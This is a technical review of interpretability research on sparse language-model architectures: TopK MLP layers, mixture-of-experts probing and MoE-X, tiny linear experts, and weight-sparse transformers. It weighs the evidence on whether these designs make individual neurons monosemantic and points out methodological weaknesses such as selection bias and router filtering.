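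| Four features, silence leaves three tokens, cross-entropy | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Four features, silence leaves three tokens, squared error | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The tie in the last row fits Bricken and colleagues' remark that squared error may not favour either kind of neuron. It also means Jermyn and colleagues' results can't be used to answer the objection.

Sharing a neuron can reduce the loss even if B is much rarer than A. Let *b* be B's share of the two features' occurrences. The average loss is 10.8*b* if the neuron fires only for A and −(1 − *b*) ln(1 − *b*) − *b* ln *b* if it fires for both, so sharing gives a lower loss as long as *b* is above roughly 1 in 18,000. A real network would do better than an even guess when the neuron is silent, so sharing would help less. If the loss on B with a silent neuron were 5 instead of 10.8, sharing would reduce the average loss only when *b* was above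 about 1 in 55.

The calculation assumes that no other neuron is available for B. With a second neuron, the network could represent A and B separately with a loss of 0, whereas sharing one neuron would give a loss of 0.69. A wider layer therefore removes the benefit of sharing, but only for as many features as it has neurons. Language has many rare patterns, and probably no practical layer is wide enough to give a neuron to every pattern that helps predict a token.

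Allowing several neurons to fire gives features another way to share neurons. If one neuron fires for A or B and another fires for A or C, the two firing together identify A. The network can then represent A precisely even though neither neuron is monosemantic. Limiting the number of active neurons makes such combinations harder, but allowing only one brings back the first problem. This is good reason to doubt that any width or limit will make *every* neuron monosemantic, though we can't predict from it how many neurons in a wide, sparse layer will be readable.

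### A language model with eight active neurons per layer

*Sparse Transformer* provides the most direct test so far. Korznikov and colleagues trained five-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer computes

MLP(*x*) = *V*_out · TopK(ReLU(*V*_in *x*))

where TopK keeps the *K* largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With *K* = 2, for example, (3.0, 0.4, 0, 1.2) becomes (3.0, 0, 0, 1.2). SoLU only makes weak activations smaller, so the LayerNorm after it can enlarge them again. Nothing can restore an activation that TopK has set to exactly zero.

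The team trained 35 models, covering seven widths from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer and five settings of *K* (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit). They chose the model with 8,192 neurons and *K* = 8 to study more closely. In that model, about 0.1% of a layer's neurons fire on any given token.

GPT-4o-mini described the neurons and judged the descriptions by detection, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Average score | 95% interval |
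|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Sparse, *K* = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82 to 0.91 |

The sparse model scores 43% higher than the dense model with the same loss, but this understates the difference because guessing alone would get about half of the examples right. If the judge guesses only when it can't identify the answer, it identified the answer for about 73% of the sparse model's examples, compared with 21% for the dense model with the same loss and 33% for the one with the same width.

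Without a limit on firing, increasing the width raises the score by about 0.10 between the narrowest and widest dense models in the table, a little under three standard errors. Limiting the layer to eight active neurons at the widest setting adds another 0.20, so the limit accounts for most of the improvement.

Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand and found a specific concept for each. One fires on loud noises, another on the moral at the end of a story, and a third on verbs such as "plan" and "discuss". Even if all 20 judgements are correct, a sample of this size is compatible with up to about 14% of neurons having no single concept.

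Their dashboards also include weaker activations, which the descriptions don't always fit. One neuron fires most strongly on the colon or dash after a phrase like "something strange", just before the story reveals the object. It also fires, at about a tenth of its peak, in a passage about a character who regrets throwing away a telephone.

The researchers then tested whether small groups of neurons were enough to produce a prediction. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Keeping 11 MLP neurons and setting all others to zero preserved about 95% of that probability, and removing those 11 from the full model reduced it to about a fifth. For 15 of the 16 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer could preserve 95% of the probability, with a median of 12.

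This shows that the neurons matter for what the model predicts. However, the test doesn't include a dense model, so it can't show how much the limit on firing reduced the size of the circuits. Some circuits were also easy to replace. For one prompt, three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but the word kept about 90% of its probability when they were removed.

### The price in width

Limiting the number of active neurons raises the loss, and adding neurons lowers it. Korznikov and colleagues summarise this trade-off with a formula fitted to their models:

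loss = 1.696 × *M*^(−0.038) × *K*^(−0.015)

Here *M* is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Reducing *K* from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3% (a factor of 8^0.015). To cancel this increase, the layer has to be 8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3 times as wide. This factor ranges from about 1.9 to 3 if we use the ends of the confidence intervals for the two exponents.

The formula accounts for 94% of the variation in loss, but most of that variation comes from width, so the fit is only weak evidence that the formula is right about the effect of *K*. For the main sparse model, it predicts a loss of about 1.44, while the measured loss was 1.466. That error is about half the predicted effect of reducing *K* from 64 to 8. The 2.3 is best treated as a rough guide for small models trained on these stories.

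It also doesn't show how many more neurons a sparse layer needs than an ordinary dense one, because a layer with *K* = 64 is already sparse. The table of scores gives a better idea, since the sparse model needed 8,192 neurons to match the loss of a dense model with 1,024. That is eight times as many neurons and MLP weights.

The extra computation is smaller because only eight neurons contribute to the output, but the layer still has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the largest eight. This takes about 2.1 million multiplications per token, roughly four times the 0.5 million or so needed for both halves of the dense layer. Layers that route each token to a few groups of neurons, which is a different kind of sparsity, avoid computing the rest.

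Very wide layers also waste neurons. Korznikov and colleagues reset rarely active neurons every 1,000 training steps to keep them in use. Even so, 3.5% of neurons were dead in the main model and 22.9% were dead in the model twice as wide with the same *K*. Doubling the width therefore increased the number of live neurons by only about 60%.

The dead neurons in the main model hardly affect its result. If the scored sample contained none of them, adding them with a score of 0.5 each would lower the average only from 0.866 to about 0.853. The same adjustment could change the widest model's average much more.

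### Compressing the sparse layer

Korznikov and colleagues also used the sparse model to observe polysemantic neurons appearing. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of one of the sparse model's layers, which had 8,192 neurons. The dense layer did this fairly accurately, with a normalised error of 0.078.

They then measured each dense neuron's average activity when a given sparse neuron fired. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with each sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with each dense neuron. For instance, one dense neuron combined four sparse neurons that respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon" and promote unrelated continuations.

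Most of the difference between 20 and 150, which Korznikov and colleagues interpret as a sign of superposition, follows from the sizes of the layers. If each of the 8,192 sparse neurons has 20 partners among the 1,024 dense neurons, each dense neuron must have 160 partners on average. Comparing 150 with 8 is more informative, because 8 is the average number of partners each dense neuron would have if each sparse neuron had only one. The dense layer mixes far more features per neuron than the compression alone requires.

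The weights support this interpretation. For each dense neuron, the team averaged the weights of its sparse partners, counting more strongly associated partners more heavily. These averages had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neurons' weights, compared with 0.15 when the team shuffled the partners.

They also found that sparse neurons that often fire together tend to share dense neurons. This is surprising because the toy models predict that sharing does the least harm when features rarely occur together. But the measure may exaggerate how much they share, because features that often occur on the same tokens will be associated with similar dense activity there anyway.

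The experiment shows that compressing a readable layer can produce polysemantic neurons like those in the superposition hypothesis. It is weaker evidence about ordinary language models, because the dense layer was trained to copy another layer rather than to predict text.

### How far the sparse model answers the objection

The sparse model was trained with cross-entropy loss, so its high score is evidence against the view that sparse layers trained with this loss are no more readable than dense ones. Bricken and colleagues made the narrower claim that changing the architecture can't make a language model *fully* monosemantic, which an average of 0.866 doesn't contradict.

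Suppose a neuron responds equally often to A and B, but its description mentions only A. With ten active and ten silent examples, the judge would get the silent ones and about half of the active ones right, for a score of 0.75. If all other neurons scored 1, an average of 0.866 would mean that just over half of the neurons were like this. The true share is probably lower, since poor descriptions and mistakes by the judge also reduce scores, but the average doesn't rule out a share that high. A neuron with two meanings could also score 1 if its description named both.

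The stories may make the task unusually easy, because their words and plots are so simple that 8,192 neurons per layer might cover most of the patterns that help predict the next token. More varied text would have many more features for the same number of neurons, and cross-entropy then favours sharing neurons between features. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that their small models can't represent more abstract features.

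The single random seed and the sample of 100 neurons per model are unlikely to explain a gap of 0.26, but Jermyn and colleagues found that training settings can change neurons without changing the loss. Varying the seed and learning rate would show how stable the gap is. The comparison also lacks a rotated or untrained baseline. It doesn't count the neurons that respond to a single token, although several of the 20 neurons examined by hand respond mainly to one word, such as "who" or "Today".

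Of the 35 models, only one sparse model has an interpretability score, so it is unknown whether *K* = 64 would have given nearly the same benefit with smaller drawbacks, or whether the score keeps rising as the layer gets wider. Korznikov and colleagues have released all the models, so anyone could score the others without further training. Testing whether the result holds for more varied text would require new models, ideally of several widths with the same *K*. If cross-entropy is what limits readable neurons, scores should fall with more varied text and recover at least partly with a wider layer.

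## Splitting the layer into experts

A layer that keeps only its eight strongest neurons still has to compute all of its neurons to find them. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer avoids most of that work by dividing its neurons into groups, called experts, and computing only a few groups for each token. Many large language models already use MoE layers because they need little compute for their size. If routing tokens to experts also made neurons more interpretable, developers would get that benefit without designing for it.

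### How a token passes through the layer

Each expert is a small MLP with its own neurons, which are usually gated. A router, normally a single linear map, gives every expert a score for the current token. The layer keeps the highest scores, converts them into weights *gᵢ* and adds up the chosen experts' outputs:

*y* = Σᵢ *gᵢEᵢ*(*x*)

Suppose four experts score 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 for a token, and the layer keeps the top two. A softmax over those two scores gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the output is 0.73*E₁*(*x*) + 0.27*E₂*(*x*). The other two experts do no computation for this token. Some models also have shared experts that process every token. Training usually includes a penalty for uneven use of the experts, because otherwise some may receive few or no tokens.

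Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* that such a layer is equivalent to one wide MLP layer. The wide layer contains all the experts' neurons, and each neuron's activation is multiplied by its expert's weight, which is zero for experts that the router didn't choose. Routing is therefore another way to combine width with activation sparsity, but its activations are much less sparse than those of the TopK layer in the previous section. The open model OLMoE-1B-7B uses 8 of the 64 experts in each layer for each token, so at most 12.5% of a layer's neurons can be active on a token, compared with about 0.1% in Korznikov and colleagues' main model.

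### Why routing might relieve the pressure to share

Features in two different experts can interfere only when the router sends a token to both. Features also occur more often among an expert's tokens than in the text as a whole. If a feature occurs on 0.1% of all tokens, and the router sends all of those tokens to an expert that handles 12.5% of the text, the feature occurs on 0.8% of that expert's tokens. In the toy models at the start, more frequent features were less likely to share a dimension.

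Routing can also prevent a neuron from firing on one of the features its weights respond to. A neuron whose weights respond to both LaTeX brackets and cooking verbs would be polysemantic in a dense layer, but it fires only on brackets if its expert never receives cooking verbs.

Dividing a layer into experts doesn't reduce the number of features per neuron. If 64 experts split the neurons and the features evenly, each expert has the same ratio as the whole layer had. The ratio rises if several experts must each have their own copy of a common feature. An MoE layer has more room for features than a dense layer with the same number of active neurons, but only because it has more neurons in total. Isolating the effect of routing would require a comparison with a dense layer of the same total width.

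### Experts in toy models

In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) divided the compress-and-rebuild network from the first section into experts. Each expert has its own weight matrix *Wᵉ* and rebuilds the whole input. Given 20 features, a dense network with six hidden dimensions represented ten of them, and a network of three two-dimensional experts represented eight. Any two features could interfere with each other in the dense network, but in the MoE only features in the same expert did.

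They then used 100 features, and each of the four networks had 20 hidden dimensions in total. They measured superposition as the number of features per dimension. For a single matrix this is ‖*W*‖²/*m*, the sum of its squared entries divided by its number of hidden dimensions, because a fully represented feature has a direction of length about 1.

| Network | Dimensions per expert | Active experts | Share of experts active |
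|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – | – |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 0.25 |

The dense network had the most features per dimension, and this figure fell as the number of experts increased. The share of active experts hardly changes between the three MoEs, so the drop comes from having more and smaller experts, not from sparser routing.

The size of the effect is uncertain because of how Chaudhari and colleagues average over experts:

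(1/*k*) Σₑ *pₑ*‖*Wᵉ*‖²/*m*

Here *k* is the number of active experts. The paper describes *pₑ* as an expert's average gating weight, and these weights add up to 1. Dividing by *k* would then make the results two times too small for 10 experts and five times too small for 20. The formula is a correct average if *pₑ* is instead how often the router picks the expert, since those frequencies add up to *k*.

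The dense network also had a lower loss at every level of feature rarity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The MoEs therefore reduced superposition partly by representing fewer features. In another experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues kept one expert active and increased the total from one to two or three. Superposition generally fell, but each additional expert added parameters.

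Finally, they trained 200 networks with 100 features and ten experts of ten dimensions each, and counted the monosemantic features in each expert. Half of the networks started with ordinary random weights, and the other half started with a router that assigned each expert its own set of features.

| Monosemantic features in an expert | Experts, random start | Experts, assigned start |
|---|---|---|
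| 0 | 461 | 335 |
| 1 | 387 | 382 |
| 2 | 138 | 227 |
| 3 | 13 | 47 |
| 4 or 5 | 1 | 9 |

That is an average of 0.7 features per expert with a random start and 1.0 with an assigned start, out of ten dimensions. Without the same count for a dense network, we can't tell whether routing raised these numbers. Chaudhari and colleagues also acknowledge that "monosemantic" has a weaker meaning here. A feature counts as monosemantic if its direction barely overlaps with the others, even if that direction doesn't match a neuron.

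In theory, enough experts could remove superposition completely. If at most five of the 100 features were active together, a network could have a separate expert for every possible set of five, which would require about 75 million experts.

### Probing experts in large language models

Herbst and colleagues provide the main evidence from real models. They applied k-sparse probing, which predicts a concept from the *k* neurons most relevant to it, to six MoE models and six dense ones. The 58 concepts were 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX documents, 20 elements of code and 10 simple properties of text, such as whether a token consists only of digits. For each concept, they compared the best layer of a dense model with the best expert in any layer of an MoE.

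The MoE models scored higher in all four categories. Their best experts often had a nearly perfect F1 with a single neuron (*k* = 1). The dense models did much worse at *k* = 1 and partly caught up as *k* increased to 64. The MoEs' scores also varied less between concepts.

OLMoE-1B-7B also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which has about as many parameters in total but uses seven times as many on each token. Herbst and colleagues infer from this that sparse routing matters more than raw capacity. However, OLMoE's layers are also about six times as wide, with 65,536 neurons each compared with 11,008 in OLMo-7B, and we have already seen that wider layers can have more interpretable neurons without any routing.

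Scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8x7B, which activates 2 of 8 experts (25%), scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates 8 of 128 (about 6%). Mixtral still scored higher than the dense models it was compared with. Herbst and colleagues conclude that the industry's move towards sparser routing is making models more monosemantic as a side effect, though they don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

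### What the router contributes to the score

For an MoE, the probes used only the tokens that the router had sent to the expert being probed. The dense probes had to separate the concept from everything else in the sample, while the router had already done part of that sorting for the MoE probes. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge this and call the router a "coarse filter". A neuron's value is effectively zero when its expert is inactive, so one can argue that the router's contribution should count, but the result then describes the router and the neuron together.

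The filter can also inflate F1. The sample for each concept starts with equal numbers of positive and negative tokens, and Herbst and colleagues don't describe rebalancing it after filtering. If an expert receives 1,500 of 2,500 LaTeX tokens and 125 of 2,500 others, a probe that always answers "LaTeX" has a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.96. A probe could therefore reach that score with a neuron that carries no information, and adding neurons could hardly improve it. Herbst and colleagues interpret a nearly flat curve close to 1 as monosemanticity.

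A simple control would be to run the dense model's probes on only the tokens that the MoE's best expert received. The appendices don't include this control.

### The best of 6,144 experts

OLMoE also has far more candidates than OLMo-7B, with 1,024 experts (64 in each of 16 layers) compared with 32 layers. Herbst and colleagues measured F1 on a held-out quarter of the tokens, but they describe no separate data for choosing the best expert. If they chose it on the same quarter, its score is inflated by chance.

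Sparser routing makes this worse because it tends to come with more experts and leaves fewer tokens for each. The table shows the results that could arise by chance alone if every layer and every expert had a true accuracy of 0.9. It assumes that the router spreads 5,000 tokens evenly and that errors are independent.

| Model | Share of experts active | Candidates | Test tokens for each | Expected best accuracy |
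|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 1,250 | 0.92 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 312 | 0.94 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 156 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.06 | 6,144 | 78 | 1.00 |

The order matches the one Herbst and colleagues found, although no candidate here is better than any other. This doesn't prove that their trend is an artefact. Real routers don't spread tokens evenly, so the experts that specialise in a concept would have larger samples and less noise. Errors on shared tokens would also be correlated. But the trend is weak evidence until someone chooses the expert on one set of tokens and scores it on another.

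Even a fair score at *k* = 1 would not show whether the winning neuron also detects other concepts. One could investigate this with Herbst and colleagues' data by listing the winning neuron for each of the 58 concepts and checking how well it predicts unrelated concepts.

### A second study with personalised models

In *Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) repeated the probing on different concepts. They trained OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral to adapt their answers to users' stated preferences, such as a formal or casual style, and probed for 20 of these preferences. Each class had about 50,000 tokens, ten times as many as Herbst and colleagues' whole sample. The MoEs again outperformed dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, including at *k* = 1.

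Islam and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive and negative tokens. A probe that always gives the same answer scores only 0.5, so unequal classes can't explain the gap. But they also kept only routed tokens, and they state that they chose the best expert on the test data. Choosing and scoring on the same data biases the score upward, though they describe it as reducing the selection problem. They concede that having more candidates favours MoEs, particularly at *k* = 1.

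The labels are noisy too, since every token in a formal reply counts as "formal", even words like "the". This second study makes it less likely that Herbst and colleagues' result depends on their choice of concepts or on F1. It can't rule out the other two explanations, because it uses the same filter and selection method.

### Whole experts as units

Herbst and colleagues also interpreted whole experts. They measured an expert's activity by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, and had a language model describe the 20 passages where the expert was most active. Another model then tried to distinguish ten passages where the expert was active from ten where other experts were. Most experts scored above 0.8, and those in Qwen3-30B-A3B often exceeded 0.9. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, and another completes jargon from role-playing games.

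The active passages all came from each expert's top 40, so these scores have the weakness of any test based on the strongest examples. The team also wrote sentences to trigger 30 of OLMoE's experts and checked whether each expert promoted the expected word. The matching expert was usually among the top eight contributors in its layer. OLMoE activates only eight experts per token, so this result shows little more than that the router chose the expert, though that is still informative because a random expert would be active only 12.5% of the time. The control result is less informative, because the experts were inactive on 80% of prompts written for other experts, while random routing would leave them inactive 87.5% of the time.

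Other researchers reach the opposite conclusion about experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites earlier findings that experts often respond to several unrelated things and that routing matches human topics only weakly. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) argues that individual experts are polysemantic but the sequence of experts a token visits across layers is not. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon took different paths through the 48 MoE layers depending on whether it marked a data type in Python code, introduced a list or separated hours from minutes. A path combines 48 routing choices, so it should be more specific than any single choice.

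These claims are compatible with Herbst and colleagues' claim about neurons. Each neuron in a 1,024-neuron expert could detect a single concept unrelated to the others, which would make the expert polysemantic even though none of its neurons are. Conversely, an expert that handles only legal text might have neurons that each mix several legal concepts.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at how neurons for different kinds of text are distributed over experts. For neuron *i* in an expert with routing weight *g*, they compute

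*Iᵢ* = √(Σₜ (*g*(*t*)*aᵢ*(*t*))²) × ‖*wᵢ*‖

where *aᵢ*(*t*) is the neuron's activation on token *t* and *wᵢ* is its output vector. This measures how much the neuron adds to the residual stream over a whole text. In six MoE models, they took the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for nine groups of text, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code.

Two samples from the same group shared 58–74% of their top neurons, and samples from different groups shared 15–24%. Random sets would share about 6%. The overlap within a group was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than it would be if the samples matched only in how many top neurons came from each expert. So the neurons inside an expert have different uses, and we can't tell which of them mattered just from knowing that the expert was active.

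Only 28–40% of a group's top neurons were exclusive to it, and most of these were in a minority of experts that also served other groups. This overlap doesn't measure polysemanticity, because a neuron that detects plural nouns would matter in both medicine and chat, and some of the nine groups cover the same subject in different formats. Zhou and colleagues still show that an expert's preferred topic is a poor substitute for examining its neurons.

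### MoE-X, a design meant to be readable

Yang and colleagues built an MoE for interpretability, called MoE-X, instead of testing existing ones. They had the experts use ReLU, so that many of their neurons output exactly zero, and biased the router toward experts in which few neurons will fire.

Counting the firing neurons directly would mean computing every expert, which would defeat the purpose of routing. Yang and colleagues estimate the number instead. They treat an expert's weights on input *i* as draws from a normal distribution with mean *μᵢ* and variance *σᵢ*². Before the ReLU, a neuron's value is then also normally distributed, with

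*μ* = Σᵢ *μᵢxᵢ* and *σ*² = Σᵢ *σᵢ*²*xᵢ*²

The expected share of firing neurons is Φ(*μ*/*σ*), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. For experts with 2,048 neurons, a ratio of −1.5 gives about 137 expected firing neurons and a ratio of −0.5 gives about 632, so the router would choose the expert with the lower ratio. Training also adjusts the expert's weights through this estimate, so favouring an expert pushes it to become sparser. The estimates tracked the real counts closely, with a correlation stronger than −0.95 between an expert's routing score and its number of active neurons.

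The first test used models trained to predict the text of chess games, where the board position gives a known set of concepts. *Coverage* is the best F1 that any neuron reaches for each board property, averaged over the properties. *Reconstruction* measures how well one can rebuild the board from neurons that reliably indicate such properties. All models used the same number of parameters per token.

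| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Ordinary MoE (Switch) | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Nearly all of the gain in coverage came from using an ordinary MoE, and MoE-X added only 0.004. MoE-X improved reconstruction more. Adding ReLU to the ordinary MoE raised the reconstruction score from 0.734 to 0.829, and the new router then raised it to 0.840. Without ReLU, the new router slightly reduced coverage. Keeping a standard router and changing only the activation function could therefore provide most of the benefit. ReLU lowered both scores in the dense model, so its benefit may be limited to experts.

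For these scores, Yang and colleagues multiplied each activation by its routing weight, so a neuron counts as silent whenever its expert is inactive, and the test covers all positions. This avoids one of the problems with Herbst and colleagues' probes. The selection problem remains, because the best F1 was chosen from 16,384 neurons in the MoEs (eight experts of 2,048 each) but from only 4,096 in the dense models. MoE-X also started from the weights of a trained dense model, which could have given it an advantage if the other models started from scratch.

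### MoE-X on ordinary text

The language models give a better comparison of typical neurons. Yang and colleagues trained them on a 10-billion-token collection of web text and scored descriptions of 1,000 random neurons. They scored each description by detection on 100 active and 100 inactive passages, with the active ones drawn equally from ten bands of activation strength. The small MoE-X matched a sparse autoencoder trained on a small GPT-2. The medium MoE-X scored higher than that autoencoder, but this is less impressive because the autoencoder was trained on a smaller model.

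How much worse the model performs depends on the baseline. The table gives perplexity on a collection of web pages. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so lower is better.

| Size | Dense GPT-2 | Ordinary MoE | MoE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 22.83 | 18.36 | 19.42 |
| Medium | 17.19 | 15.43 | 14.78 |

MoE-X was about 6% worse than the ordinary MoE at the small size and 4% better at the medium size. Results on three other datasets were also mixed, so MoE-X's special features don't seem to make it consistently worse. MoE-X did better than GPT-2 but used more computation and memory. The small MoE-X used 180 million parameters per token, compared with 124 million for GPT-2, and it had to store all eight experts.

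### Monet and very small experts

Monet, short for "mixture of monosemantic experts", uses smaller and more numerous experts than an ordinary MoE. Yang and colleagues included two versions of it in their chess test. Both scored below the dense GELU model and the ordinary MoE on coverage (0.312 and 0.283) and reconstruction (0.528 and 0.482).

Yang and colleagues suspect that the cause is Monet's method of finding experts quickly. The method scores the entries in two short lists and identifies each expert by one entry from each list. With 100 entries per list, 200 scores are enough to rank 10,000 experts. But the experts at positions (3, 7) and (3, 9) both depend on the score of entry 3 in the first list, so raising that score raises both, and they can't specialise independently. Yang and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The chess test also scored individual neurons, whereas Monet's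 name suggests that its designers meant people to interpret whole experts.

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, shrinks each expert to a single neuron and removes its activation function. The layer computes

*y* = Σᵢ *gᵢ*(*wᵢ*ⁱⁿ · *x*)*wᵢ*ᵒᵘᵗ

where only eight of the gating weights *gᵢ* are non-zero. A full layer adds up several such sums. Once the router has chosen the neurons and their weights, the rest is a linear map that researchers can analyse exactly. The neurons still have a privileged basis because the router selects them one at a time.

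Schug compared this layer with dense layers, an ordinary MoE and PEER, an earlier design with tiny experts. At each of four training computation budgets, Schug trained models of several sizes and compared the best of each type. The new layer had competitive or better perplexity at every budget. Adding an activation function to its neurons made perplexity worse, raising it from 18.2 to between 20.6 and 21.1 at the largest budget. Models trained with the same computation can still need different amounts of memory. The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters, and the new layer may use less than 0.1% of its parameters on a given token.

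To study interpretability, Schug trained a four-layer model on simple children's stories and treated each set of gating weights as one circuit. Similar tokens tended to have similar circuits. Names clustered near pronouns, and the circuit for "dog" resembled those for other animals. For "wore", however, the nearest circuits had no apparent connection in meaning. Schug measured groups of neurons that the router selects together and gives no comparable score for single neurons. A single neuron could still be polysemantic, since it can belong to many groups.

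## Removing most of the connections

The sparse designs described so far limit which neurons are active on each token. Designers can instead limit the connections between neurons by fixing most of the network's weights at zero. Each neuron then has only a few inputs and outputs, so a researcher can try to work out its role from its connections as well as from the text that activates it.

### Few connections per neuron

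Suppose two ReLU neurons read four channels (coordinates) of the residual stream. Each channel is 1 if the recent text contains a certain kind of token and 0 otherwise. The table gives the neurons' input weights.

| Channel | Dense, neuron A | Dense, neuron B | Sparse, neuron A | Sparse, neuron B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single quote | 0.9 | −0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Double quote | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Digit | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
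| Comma | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

In the dense version, a comma alone activates both neurons, and describing either one requires considering all four channels. In the sparse version, neuron A can respond only to quotation marks and neuron B only to digits.

Weight sparsity sets the same weights to zero for every input, whereas activation sparsity sets different neurons to zero on different tokens. A network can have one without the other. For example, both of the sparsely connected neurons fire if the text contains a quotation mark and a digit, and a layer that keeps only its strongest neuron active may still have all eight connections.

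A neuron with few connections can still have more than one meaning. If A read the comma channel instead of the double-quote channel, it would still have two connections but would respond to two unrelated things.

Weight sparsity also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating its coordinates would make most of the zero weights non-zero. Single residual channels can therefore be worth interpreting in these models, although they aren't neurons in the sense used here.

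### Training with one weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is non-zero.

After every training step, the training procedure keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the others to zero. For example, if a matrix of four weights may keep two, (0.9, −0.4, 0.05, 0.3) becomes (0.9, −0.4, 0, 0). The optimiser still computes updates for the zeroed weights, so a connection can return if a later update makes its weight large enough. Training begins with all connections and usually removes most of them gradually over the first half of the run.

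The activations are also mildly sparse. At each site, the model keeps the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values, a much looser limit than Korznikov and colleagues set. Gao and colleagues found that some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

### Finding the circuit for a task

The team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each one, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform the task. A circuit here consists of nodes (neurons, attention channels, and reads from or writes to residual channels) and the non-zero weights between them.

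To find the circuit, they train an on/off switch for every node, with a penalty for each node left on. A node that is off is fixed at its average activation over the training data. The remaining circuit has to reach a loss of 0.15 on the task, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

At equal pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the dense model's. Removing only a circuit from the network severely impaired performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

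The 16-fold difference is in the number of connections, not neurons. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense network has 100 connections between them, while a network that keeps one in ten has 10. The sparse circuit is then ten times smaller by this count, but a reader still has ten neurons to understand.

### Closing a string, step by step

The simplest circuit predicts which quotation mark closes a string. Gao and colleagues describe it as two neurons in the first MLP layer and one attention head in a later layer. They call units 985 and 460 neurons in the text but label them residual channels in the diagram. The diagram's label fits better, because unit 460 has to take clearly negative values and a neuron's GELU output never falls below about −0.17. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, identify the circuit's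 two neurons as 863, which fires on double quotes, and 2790, which fires on single quotes.

| Opening token | Neuron 863 | Neuron 2790 | Channel 985 | Channel 460 | Predicted closing mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double quote | Fires | Silent | Positive | Positive | Double |
| Single quote | Silent | Fires | Positive | Negative | Single |

Both neurons raise channel 985, which marks the position of an opening quote. They push channel 460, which records the type of quote, in opposite directions. At the end of the string, the attention head attends to a token with a high value in channel 985 and copies that token's channel 460 value. A positive value favours a double quote and a negative value a single one.

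This reading also matches the published size of the circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections. If each neuron needs one input, the nine connections are two into the neurons, four from the neurons to the two channels, two from the channels to the attention head and one from the head to its output.

The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections, 32 of which serve no purpose in this task. Someone starting from the weights alone would also have to work out what those 32 do.

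A second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average as one among 20, so the circuit should fail on long nested lists. Tests confirmed that the full model, not just the pruned circuit, fails on these lists, as do similarly capable dense models. This correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the mechanism than the circuit's small size is.

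This circuit is harder to trace, however. Its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the nodes left out of the simplified account have another 1,217.

### What the zeros cost

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the loss. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights reduces both circuit size and loss. Each neuron then has fewer connections on average, and there are more possible positions for the non-zero weights. Training on more data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

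Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and the survey by Barez and colleagues still lists this as a challenge. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the hardware for this is about 16 times as fast as the hardware for everything else, and models with scattered non-zero weights can't use it efficiently. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to match the best dense ones.

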